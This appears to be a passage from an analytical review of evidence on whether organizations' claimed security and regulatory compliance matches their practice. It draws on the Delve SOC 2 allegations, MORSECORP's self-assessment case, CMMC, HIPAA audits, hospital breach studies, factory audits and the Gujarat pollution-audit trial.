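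The undisputed facts are mostly about what happened afterwards. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company and its start-up accelerator, Y Combinator, had "parted ways," according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Several customers announced they were moving to competitors. One was LiteLLM, an AI software company certified through Delve. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reported that LiteLLM decided to redo its certifications with a different vendor and an independent auditor after malware compromised the open-source version of its product. The malware doesn't prove that the certifications were false, since a company with a genuine SOC 2 report can be attacked too.

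Existing safeguards might not have caught the alleged fraud quickly. Accounting rules require auditors to be independent and to reach their own conclusions. But the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, requires firms in its program to have a peer review only once every three years, and a firm that approved everything could issue hundreds of reports in that time. Buyers don't necessarily look closely either. Chio, who runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, says that purchasing departments demand the report and move on once they have it.

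The most persuasive part of DeepDelver's account describes how the writer's company dealt with Delve, because it also reflects badly on that company. The company had no time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway. It also accepted Delve's offer of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000, after Delve had first asked for $15,000. That works out to only $30 an hour for the test, even if everything else was free. The writer says the company got only a vulnerability scan, but the public web page Delve generated for it also listed a penetration test.

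## Self-reported security compared with measured security

PwC's opinions on Facebook were hard to check because nobody else had measured the same controls over the same period. US defense contractors are a better test of self-reported security. Since late 2020, the Defense Department has required contractors that handle sensitive information to score their own security on a fixed scale and submit the result, and occasionally somebody else has scored the same company.

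### How contractors score themselves

The scale is based on NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors must meet them if their systems hold "controlled unclassified information," which is sensitive but not classified. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) starts every company at 110 and subtracts points for each unmet requirement, taking off more for more dangerous omissions.

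| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Let only authorized users into the system |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Don't reassign old user names for a set period |
| 3 or 5, depending on how much is missing | 2 | Multi-factor authentication |
| No score possible without it | 1 | A written system security plan |

A company with only a plan would lose 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible result. Because the requirements are weighted differently, a middling score can be hard to interpret. For example, a company that met 88 of the 110 requirements would score zero if the 22 it missed were each worth five points.

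The method gives little credit for unfinished work. If a company has rolled out 75 percent of its multi-factor authentication, the requirement counts as unmet, even if the company plans to finish. But a requirement can count as met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the company has a suitable plan to fix it. It can also count as met despite an isolated exception, such as a specialized machine that can't run the required software. A company that scores itself decides, at least at first, which of its failings belong in those categories.

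The Department of Defense assigns only "Low" confidence to a score that a contractor gives itself after reviewing its own security plan. For "Medium" confidence, government staff read the plan and look for descriptions that don't satisfy the requirements. They compare the plan with practice only for "High" confidence, when they also examine evidence such as recent scans and inventories, and may ask the company to demonstrate a safeguard.

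### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP is a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it gave itself a security score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure in the government's system until June 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

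The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. A company scoring 104 has missed two to six requirements, while one scoring −142 has missed at least 56. People could reasonably disagree about whether a deficiency was temporary, but each disagreement would change the score by at most five points.

The scores are 18 months apart, so some of the difference could reflect a real decline or a change in the systems covered. The second score came from a consultant, not a government assessor, and consultants who sell repairs have a reason to be strict. But MORSE admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023, and that it had lacked a consolidated written plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it submitted the score of 104. These admissions make the case stronger evidence than most FTC settlements.

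MORSE may have believed its first score of 104, but leaving it in place for 11 months after the consultant's warning is harder to excuse. MORSE corrected the score three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first of its kind to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score after receiving a lower one from an outside party.

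### Paying insiders to report

According to the law firm Foley (2025), the government learned about MORSE from Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, who sued under the False Claims Act in January 2023. The Act makes contractors liable for knowingly submitting false claims for payment. Even an invoice that doesn't mention security can be false if the contractor knows it lacks safeguards the contract requires.

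A private person can file such a suit on the government's behalf. The court keeps the complaint sealed while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the person who filed it receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, according to *Our Successes*, a page by Berich's lawyers, Whistleblower Law Collaborative. MORSE paid $4.6 million in March 2025, and Berich received $851,000 of it, or 18.5 percent.

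Insiders also started three other cases about the same requirements:

- Penn State paid $1.25 million in October 2024. The government alleged that the university had admitted to gaps in its security but misstated when it would close them.
- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, paid $8.4 million in May 2025 over an internal system that allegedly lacked required controls.
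- Georgia Tech paid $875,000 in September 2025. The government alleged that the university's score of 98 described a campus-wide computer system that did not exist.

These three settlements resolved allegations without admissions like MORSE's, and none produced a second score to compare with the first. The Georgia Tech allegation illustrates that a score can also mislead by describing the wrong system, which an assessor could miss even after checking every deduction.

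The rewards make it riskier for a company to skip a control. A security chief who can collect close to a fifth of a settlement is a little like a strict auditor, but if the company replaces him with a lenient one, it creates another potential witness. He also knows better than an outside auditor where to look. PwC needed Facebook to tell it about a data sale, whereas Berich ran the department whose work the score described. SB 53 protects AI employees who report violations but does not give them a share of the penalty.

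The chance of getting caught still seems low. MORSE's cybersecurity settlement was the ninth since the Justice Department announced its initiative in 2021, and the two largest were $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The Defense Department alone relies on about 200,000 companies, although many of them hold no sensitive information. The Act also covers only dealings with the government, and its rewards for reporting problems don't help when employees haven't noticed the problem, as with the unpatched portal at Equifax.

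MORSE's settlement might discourage some contractors from hiring a consultant, since a bad result would require them to lower their score. The law limits this tactic by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, but a company that never thought to get a second opinion would be harder to sue.

### The scores that nobody publishes

The Defense Department should have the data for a much better comparison. Before government assessors carry out a High assessment, the contractor must score itself and submit the result. Every completed High assessment should therefore produce two scores for the same company at nearly the same time. Under a contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the department posts its own score to the same system as the contractor's.

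Those scores are not public, and there is little published evidence about how they differ. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a 2019 report in which the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. That audit came before the department began collecting self-scores, so it suggests that gaps were widespread but does not show how far contractors overstated their security.

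The government's pairs of self-reported and assessed scores would probably still understate the usual gap. A contractor that expects an assessment has more reason to score itself carefully than one that doesn't. The department also planned to decide how often to assess a company based partly on a program's importance and risk, so the companies it assessed may not resemble the rest.

The public cases have a different bias, toward large gaps, because nobody has much reason to sue a contractor that claims a score of 104 but deserves 98. Even large gaps stay out of the public cases when no outsider calculates a second score and no employee complains. MORSE's 246-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the average error, and the number of settlements is a poor guide to how many contractors have a serious one.

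Random selection would solve most of this. The department could rescore 100 randomly chosen contractors without letting them revise their existing scores. If 30 had overstated their scores by more than 50 points, the true share among all contractors would probably be between 21 and 39 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but far more informative than another settlement would be.

### From self-scores to outside certification

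For several years, the department required contractors to meet the 110 requirements but had no systematic way to check whether they did. Congress told it to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors, and in 2020 it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to confirm that they were following existing rules. According to GAO, the program was a response to the inspector general's finding. After complaints about the program's complexity and cost, the department simplified it and issued a final rule in 2024.

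CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, which covers less sensitive information, companies check themselves against 15 requirements every year. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Some Level 2 companies may assess themselves every three years, but those with defense-related controlled information were to be assessed by an accredited private firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government staff do the assessment.

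The private assessors face some checks that do not appear in the allegations about Delve. An assessment firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by government staff and get authorization from The Cyber AB, an accreditation body. But contractors still hire the firms, so they still have an incentive to choose a lenient one.

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, planned to introduce the levels over three years. Phase 1, which relies on self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. Phase 2 would have brought in the private assessors a year later, but the department suspended it on July 13, 2026. The department says that self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" will continue.

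Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of that reporting, one option was a narrower version of Phase 2, but the department had not approved it or set a new date. As of December 2026, CMMC remains in Phase 1, so for most contractors the department again relies on the kind of score that it rates as low-confidence under its own method.

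### Cost and the shortage of assessors

In the Department of War's announcement, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, justified suspending the CMMC phase 2 requirements by citing "prohibitive compliance costs," especially for small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of defense contractors. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses to comply. The department had earlier estimated that a single assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

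The cost of an assessment differs from the cost of the security it examines. Federal News Network obtained internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's request for comments, 509 of them from the defense industry. As Hive Systems recounts, companies often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some objected to assessors' fees, but contractors were already required to do most of the work behind the other complaints. A company that finds preparing for an assessment ruinously expensive may not have been meeting the requirements it had promised to meet, so some complaints about cost are weak evidence of a gap between promised and actual security.

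The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. In December 2025 there were 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors. If only one contractor in ten needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 72 a year. GAO found that the department had not worked out how to handle a shortage and planned to rely on waivers if necessary. It warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. Experts in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) called for thousands of assessors instead of around 100.

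*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies also told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security." She pointed out that an assessment describes a company on one occasion, and that CMMC does not address the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. Both criticisms are fair, but the first also applies to the remaining self-assessments, which Level 2 contractors carry out only every three years. In between, a company official affirms each year that the company still complies. That affirmation may make a false claim easier to prosecute, but it doesn't test whether the company complies.

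More than half of the respondents favored the pause, according to Davies. They mostly had something at stake, as did its opponents. The Cyber AB, which wrote that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification," accredits the firms that would do the verifying. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon information chief who helped create CMMC, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys by companies that sell compliance products, which found contractors' confidence rising while their ability to prove compliance lagged. The vendors profit from that conclusion, though MORSE is an extreme example of the same gap between confidence and proof.

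### Audits of hospitals and insurers

In 2016 and 2017, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audited 166 "covered entities," such as hospitals and insurers, and 41 "business associates," which handle patient data for them. It did not pick these organizations because of a breach or a whistleblower. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires both groups to analyze and reduce the risks to electronic patient records.

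Each audit covered only some of the rules. Auditors examined the risk analyses of 63 covered entities and all 41 business associates, and scored each from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no serious attempt). Only 16 of these 104 organizations, about 15 percent, earned a good score, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018).

Results were similarly bad for the next step, managing the risks. According to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020), 94 percent of covered entities and 88 percent of business associates failed to take appropriate measures.

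These figures compare what the law required with the documents that organizations sent to the auditors, whereas the MORSE case compares two scores for the same organization. They show that many organizations lacked an adequate document to follow, a problem that comes before any gap between policy and practice. This is hard to reconcile with symbolic adoption, which should at least have produced good paperwork. The capacity explanation fits better, since a small clinic may lack the time or expertise to write a risk analysis.

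The auditors may also have been strict. Bricker's *HHS OCR announces results of most recent round of HIPAA audits* reports that they found 98 percent of covered entities had left something out of the privacy notice they must give patients. This notice is a short public document that an organization can largely copy from a template. If almost everyone fails, a failing mark covers everything from a missing sentence to a missing notice, so the five-point scale for risk analysis is more informative.

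The sample was also not perfectly representative. HHS chose the business associates from lists that the audited covered entities supplied, and it audited only 41 of them. But neither group entered the sample because of a serious security incident, so the 15 percent figure is better evidence of ordinary conditions than settlements are.

But these were desk audits, in which officials read documents without testing systems. A hospital that bought an excellent risk analysis from a consultant and ignored it could have scored well, while one with a careless analysis and a diligent technician would have scored badly. To identify a hospital that ignored its analysis, researchers would need evidence from outside its files, such as its breach record.

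## Statistical studies of which organizations comply only on paper

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues looked for American hospitals whose security was mostly for show. They followed about 80 percent of the country's hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882. They knew which security technologies each hospital had, but not whether anyone used them properly, so they tried to infer that from breach records.

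### Sorting hospitals by their breaches

The researchers counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, including antivirus software, firewalls, encryption and iris scanners. They call this count "IT security investment," although it measures neither spending nor written policies. Each technology counts equally, so a spyware filter adds as much as encryption. They took most of the breaches from a public list kept by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group.

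Angst and colleagues then fitted a growth mixture model, which assumes that a population contains hidden groups, each with its own trend. They chose two groups because the theory of symbolic adoption describes two kinds of organization. The model estimated each group's starting risk of a breach, how that risk changed over time, and the probability that each hospital belonged to each group. After fitting the model, they tested which traits went with which group. They called the hospitals with steeply rising risk symbolic adopters and the others substantive adopters, meaning hospitals that had built security into their daily work.

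The study's total of 938 breaches counts some events more than once. A hospital is counted once for every year in which it had a breach, and a breach anywhere in a hospital system counts against every hospital in that system. The researchers counted this way because more than 77 percent of the hospitals used a patient index that covered their whole system. But one stolen laptop at a chain of 150 hospitals could add 150 to the total. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, which looks more like the effect of one or two breaches at large chains than a nationwide surge.

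### The traits of each group

| Trait | Symbolic adopters | Substantive adopters | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | For-profit | Nonprofit | Owners want quick returns, and security pays off slowly |
| Hospital system | Smaller | Larger | Large systems have more money and attract more scrutiny |
| Hospital size | Fewer beds | More beds | Same as for systems |
| Age | Older | Younger | Old routines and old computer systems are hard to change |
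| Teaching | No | Yes | Research and training need good systems |
| Religious affiliation | Yes | No | Security is far from the hospital's mission |
| Other technology | Less, and more common | More, and rarer | Early adopters want the benefits, while late ones want to look respectable |

These are tendencies, so a hospital with every trait in the second column could still belong to the substantive group. The researchers predicted six of the seven directions correctly. They had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters and came up with the explanation in the table after the data showed the opposite.

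The result for religious hospitals is the weakest, since it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had no database of religious hospitals, so they took a list of Catholic ones and added any hospital with a word like "Methodist" or "Baptist" in its name. Shoja and Marakas (2019), in *Security failure in electronic health record systems*, instead report that religious hospitals are less likely to be symbolic adopters, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

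For-profit ownership has by far the largest coefficient, multiplying the odds of being in the symbolic group by about 80, with a margin of error from about 6 to more than 1,000. An estimate this large and imprecise often means that one group consists almost entirely of one kind of member. For-profit hospitals also tended to belong to large systems, and a system's breach counted against all its hospitals. The symbolic group may therefore consist largely of a few for-profit chains that had breaches late in the period. The published code for the model does not account for hospitals in the same chain sharing a breach, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

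If the model is roughly right, the symbolic group must also have been small, at fewer than one hospital in ten. In the model, a symbolic adopter's yearly risk of a breach from 2011 to 2013 was on average about 29 percentage points higher than a substantive adopter's, but only 2.4 percent of all hospitals had a breach in an average year. For-profit hospitals made up about a fifth of the sample, so most of them were probably not symbolic adopters.

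### Security technology and breaches over time

Angst and colleagues found that, across all hospitals, each additional security technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a reported breach in 2005. They had expected hospitals with more technology to have fewer breaches. The association did not weaken later. To check whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy technology, they compared purchases in one year with breaches in another, but the results barely changed.

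When they let the effect differ between the groups, they got the following results, converted here from the study's coefficients into odds.

| Change in the odds of a breach with each extra technology | Symbolic adopters | Substantive adopters |
|---|---|---|
| In 2005 | 11% lower (not statistically significant) | 46% higher |
| In 2013 | 45% higher | 71% higher |

In the symbolic group, security technology had no clear association with breaches at first but was associated with more breaches later. In the substantive group, it was associated with more breaches from the start, and the increase after 2005 was too small to distinguish from chance.

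The researchers' coefficients don't support their conclusion that security investments prevent breaches over time only for substantive adopters. By 2013, each additional technology was associated with a larger increase in breaches among substantive adopters than among symbolic ones. Substantive adopters did better because their underlying trend was better, regardless of their technology. At the average level of technology, the gap between the two groups' yearly breach risk grew from 0.3 percentage points in 2005 to 9 points in 2009 and 38 points in 2013.

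### Did symbolic adopters have fewer breaches at first?

The best-known version of the study's result is that security for show works for a while. In a University of Alberta article, Emily Block, one of the researchers, compared symbolic adopters to people who buy an alarm system for the sticker and never turn the alarm on. She said symbolic adopters have fewer breaches than serious adopters, "but only in the short term." In her view, the sticker deters burglars until they start looking through the windows. Serious adopters make mistakes while they change how they work, and improve once staff get used to the new routines.

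The study gives this claim little support. In 2005, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the estimate was slightly worse for symbolic adopters, who were clearly worse off by 2006. The published coefficients imply a lower starting risk for symbolic adopters with about four or more of the ten technologies, but only nine hospitals in the sample had a breach in 2005. The researchers got similar results when they left 2005 out.

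If well-equipped symbolic adopters did start with fewer reported breaches, there are at least three other possible reasons.

These hospitals may have been smaller targets. A small hospital has fewer records to steal and fewer employees who might lose a laptop. Hospitals with more beds, in larger systems, or with more of other kinds of technology all reported more breaches, although the result for systems partly reflects how the researchers counted. Size could therefore explain why the risk started low, but it is a weaker explanation for why the risk then rose so steeply, unless criminals turned to small hospitals later.

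It is also plausible that symbolic adopters detect fewer of their breaches. A count of known breaches in June 2017 would have shown none at Equifax, although attackers were already in its network. An intrusion detection system finds intruders only if somebody reads its alerts. This could explain why, in 2005, more technology was associated with more reported breaches among substantive adopters but not among symbolic ones. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations discover only one breach in ten. If that is anywhere near right, differences in detection could easily be larger than differences in security.

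Finally, some hospitals may not have disclosed their breaches. The data include only breaches that became public, and federal law did not require hospitals to report breaches of patient records until September 2009. A hospital that concealed its breaches before then and disclosed them afterwards would appear to get worse, so reporting could explain both the low start and the later rise. The model fits one steady trend to each group over all nine years, so its estimate for 2006 depends heavily on what happened later. The separation between the groups by 2006 therefore does not rule out this explanation. Repeating the analysis with breaches from 2010 onward, when all the hospitals were under the same reporting rule, would be a better test.

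### Nobody observed symbolic adoption

The study's model classified hospitals as symbolic adopters because their breaches followed a rising pattern. Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether their encryption was switched on. The group's higher number of breaches is therefore largely a result of how the group was defined, and does not show that symbolic adopters suffer more breaches.

The sorting is also uncertain for individual hospitals. Only about 2 percent of the yearly observations include a breach, so the model had very little evidence about most hospitals. It would probably classify a careless hospital that avoided a breach for nine years by luck as a substantive adopter. Hospitals that the model assigned to the symbolic group had, on average, only an 80 percent probability of belonging there.

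The six correct predictions are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, because the breach data alone did not guarantee them. But small, old hospitals with little technology would also be the most likely to lack capacity. For-profit ownership fits symbolic adoption better than it fits lack of capacity, though it also fits deterrence. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by inspecting 50 hospitals from each group and asking why any technology was neglected.

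### What happens after an organization promises

Comparing organizations before and after they make a formal commitment avoids some of these problems. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) makes this comparison for hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records. The federal government paid hospitals to adopt these records. To qualify for the first stage of the program, a hospital had to declare, among other things, that it had analyzed its security risks. The hospital made this attestation itself, unlike PwC's opinion on Facebook, which came from an accountant.

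Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. The results depended on the kind of breach:

- Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term, with no further improvement the next year.
- Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and fell later.
- Malicious breaches by insiders showed no link to attestation.

If hospitals had merely signed a form, none of these numbers should have changed. The early rise in accidents fits Block's description of staff struggling with new routines better than anything in her own study does, although a hospital that has just analyzed its risks may notice more accidents. The pattern for malicious insiders also makes sense, since an employee who is allowed to open patients' records can misuse them even if the hospital's paperwork is excellent.

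The main weakness is that hospitals chose whether to attest. Matching can make two groups similar in recorded traits, but not in how much managers care about security. The study also cannot separate the effect of the security requirement from that of the new records system, which arrived as part of the same program.

The earlier *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) gives a less encouraging result. It analyzed 243 hospitals with equations that let compliance and breaches affect each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. This looks like a means-ends gap, in which a competent hospital gains no security from meeting the rules. However, the study measured *perceived* compliance. A hospital's opinion of itself may be a poor guide to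 what it does, as MORSECORP's score of 104 was, so the measure could also have hidden a real effect of compliance on security.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. They compared the facilities' later compliance to see which had kept that commitment. Facilities were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

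Inspection and threats can work differently, which may explain why the two findings about regulators seem to conflict. A manager who volunteers while inspectors are nearby may mean it, whereas one who volunteers to escape a penalty has what he wanted once he signs. Regulators also don't choose at random whom to watch or threaten, so some of the difference may come from the kind of facility that attracts each treatment. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The result for poor compliers is less surprising but more useful, because it suggests that regulators should be slowest to accept promises from the companies that most need to change.

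Customers can have a similar influence. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how fully to comply with international management standards. Their choice depended on customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. A buyer who asked only for the certificate could not have known how fully a company complied.

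### Who does the checking

Audit data don't include gaps between policy and practice that the auditor missed, so the results depend on the auditor as much as on the company. The best statistical evidence on this comes from factories that supply foreign brands. In 2012, a factory fire in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard forbidding such hazards.

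Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, using the records of one of the world's largest supply chain auditing companies. They measured the number of violations auditors reported on matters such as child labor, wages, working hours and fire safety, which averaged 6.5 per audit. They compared audits of the same factory to remove the effect of differences between factories that stayed constant, and adjusted for how many times auditors had already visited.

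| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The longest-serving auditor had more years at the company | More, but by less with each year |
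| An auditor had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

The effects are modest. When the factory paid for the audit, auditors reported an average of 5.9 violations instead of 6.5, a much smaller drop than a corrupted audit would produce. But the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the same company did every audit in the sample. A factory that can choose a lenient auditor might lower its count by much more than 0.6 violations. The 4 percent effect for familiar auditors is also too small to explain PwC's reversal on Facebook.

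The finding on training looks the most practical, because an audit firm can pay for courses. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses instead of two would report about one more violation per audit. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot falsified payrolls, which may be why they mattered and graduate degrees did not. The results on gender are harder to use. Some auditors suggested in interviews that women on the teams found it easier to get female workers to talk, but the data cannot confirm that this explains the results.

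The audit company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. This makes it less likely that the company sent its best auditors to the worst factories, though random assignment would have been better.

A more basic problem is that nobody checked the factories a second time. Short and colleagues treat more reported violations as a sign of a better audit, but a fussy auditor also reports more. A locked exit and a missing first-aid kit each count as one violation. They cite research on government inspectors in which beginners report everything because they cannot judge which violations are dangerous. Inspecting the same factory again soon after the audit would show which auditors were right, and researchers have used such back-checks in a randomized trial.

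### Candidate predictors

The factory results come from the strongest comparisons in these studies, but they show what predicts auditors' reports, not whether a company follows its own policies. The hospital findings are directly about information security, but the inference behind them is the weakest. A buyer or regulator looking for warning signs would do better to start with a poor compliance record than with a hospital's age or ownership.

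| Candidate predictor | Direction found | Study | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit ownership | More symbolic adoption | Angst and colleagues | Information security, but inferred from breaches |
| Small size, small system, old age or little other technology | More symbolic adoption | Angst and colleagues | Same |
| Teaching hospital | Less symbolic adoption | Angst and colleagues | Same |
| Religious affiliation | Disputed | Angst and colleagues; Shoja and Marakas | Same |
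| More security technology | More reported breaches | Angst and colleagues | Information security |
| Attesting to federal requirements for health records | Fewer outside breaches soon; fewer accidents later | Kwon and Johnson, 2018 | Information security |
| Perceived compliance, in hospitals with mature security | No effect on security | Kwon and Johnson, 2013 | Information security |
| Poor compliance record | Promises kept less often | Short and Toffel | Air pollution |
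| Close watching by regulators | Promises kept more often | Short and Toffel | Air pollution |
| Promise made under explicit threat | Promises kept less often | Short and Toffel | Air pollution |
| Monitoring and expected penalties by customers | Companies adjust compliance to them | Christmann and Taylor | Management standards |
| Audited company pays the auditor | Fewer violations reported | Short and colleagues | Factory labor standards |
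| Auditor has visited before | Fewer violations reported | Short and colleagues | Factory labor standards |
| Better-trained auditors | More violations reported | Short and colleagues | Factory labor standards |
| All-male audit team | Fewer violations reported | Short and colleagues | Factory labor standards |

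## Randomized trials of audits, inspections and training

Regulators tend to inspect the companies they worry about most, so inspected companies often have worse records than uninspected ones, even when inspections help. Comparing a company with its own past can make inspections look more effective than they are. Levine (2012), a researcher at Berkeley, explained to Congress that an employer inspected after an unusually bad year for injuries would probably have had a better next year even without the inspection.

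Random assignment avoids both problems. If researchers choose which plants get a new kind of audit by coin toss, the two groups should be alike on average, even in things nobody recorded, such as how much managers care about the rules. Any later difference comes from the audit or from chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. FTC case files don't allow this comparison because the agency chose which companies to charge. The studies of hospitals and factories have the same problem to a lesser degree.

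### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict because auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

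Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to plants and auditors, an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants in the study paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The state pollution board thought the reports were inaccurate and gave them only a cursory review. The industry then asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board didn't act on them, but lost the case.

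With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
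- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened but not when to expect one.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

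Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

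The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old one, auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit. They reported airborne particle levels between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of plants. Back-checks found levels in that range at only 19 percent of plants and levels above the limit at 59 percent. With a reading slightly under the limit, a plant passes, and the reading is less likely to look suspicious than a very low one.

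Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in 2010 audited plants under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on more honest firms joining the program. Most of these auditors evidently knew how to take accurate readings and did so when they had a reason to.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per liter. The legal limit was 30, but the back-checks averaged 191 at plants that released wastewater without sending it for further treatment. A plant could make a large cut and still be far over the limit, which helps explain why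 the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap a few extremely high readings taken under the old system. They think those readings are genuine because the plants had bad records.

The dirtiest plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if an audit reported their pollution accurately. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit. This fits the deterrence explanation, since accurate audits made violations more likely to be exposed, and plants cut their pollution where exposure was likely to bring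 severe penalties.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Which parts of the new system mattered

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the trial shows only that the package worked. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

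Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no similar jump under the old system. However, the study did not randomize the timing, and the mix of audit firms also changed that year. Accuracy pay also can't explain the whole difference between the systems, because auditors under the new system had reported more pollution than those under the old one since the first season.

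The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors with a reading that was recently checked at those plants became more accurate there. Duflo and colleagues think the auditors had realized that they might be checked there too, but they call this evidence tentative.

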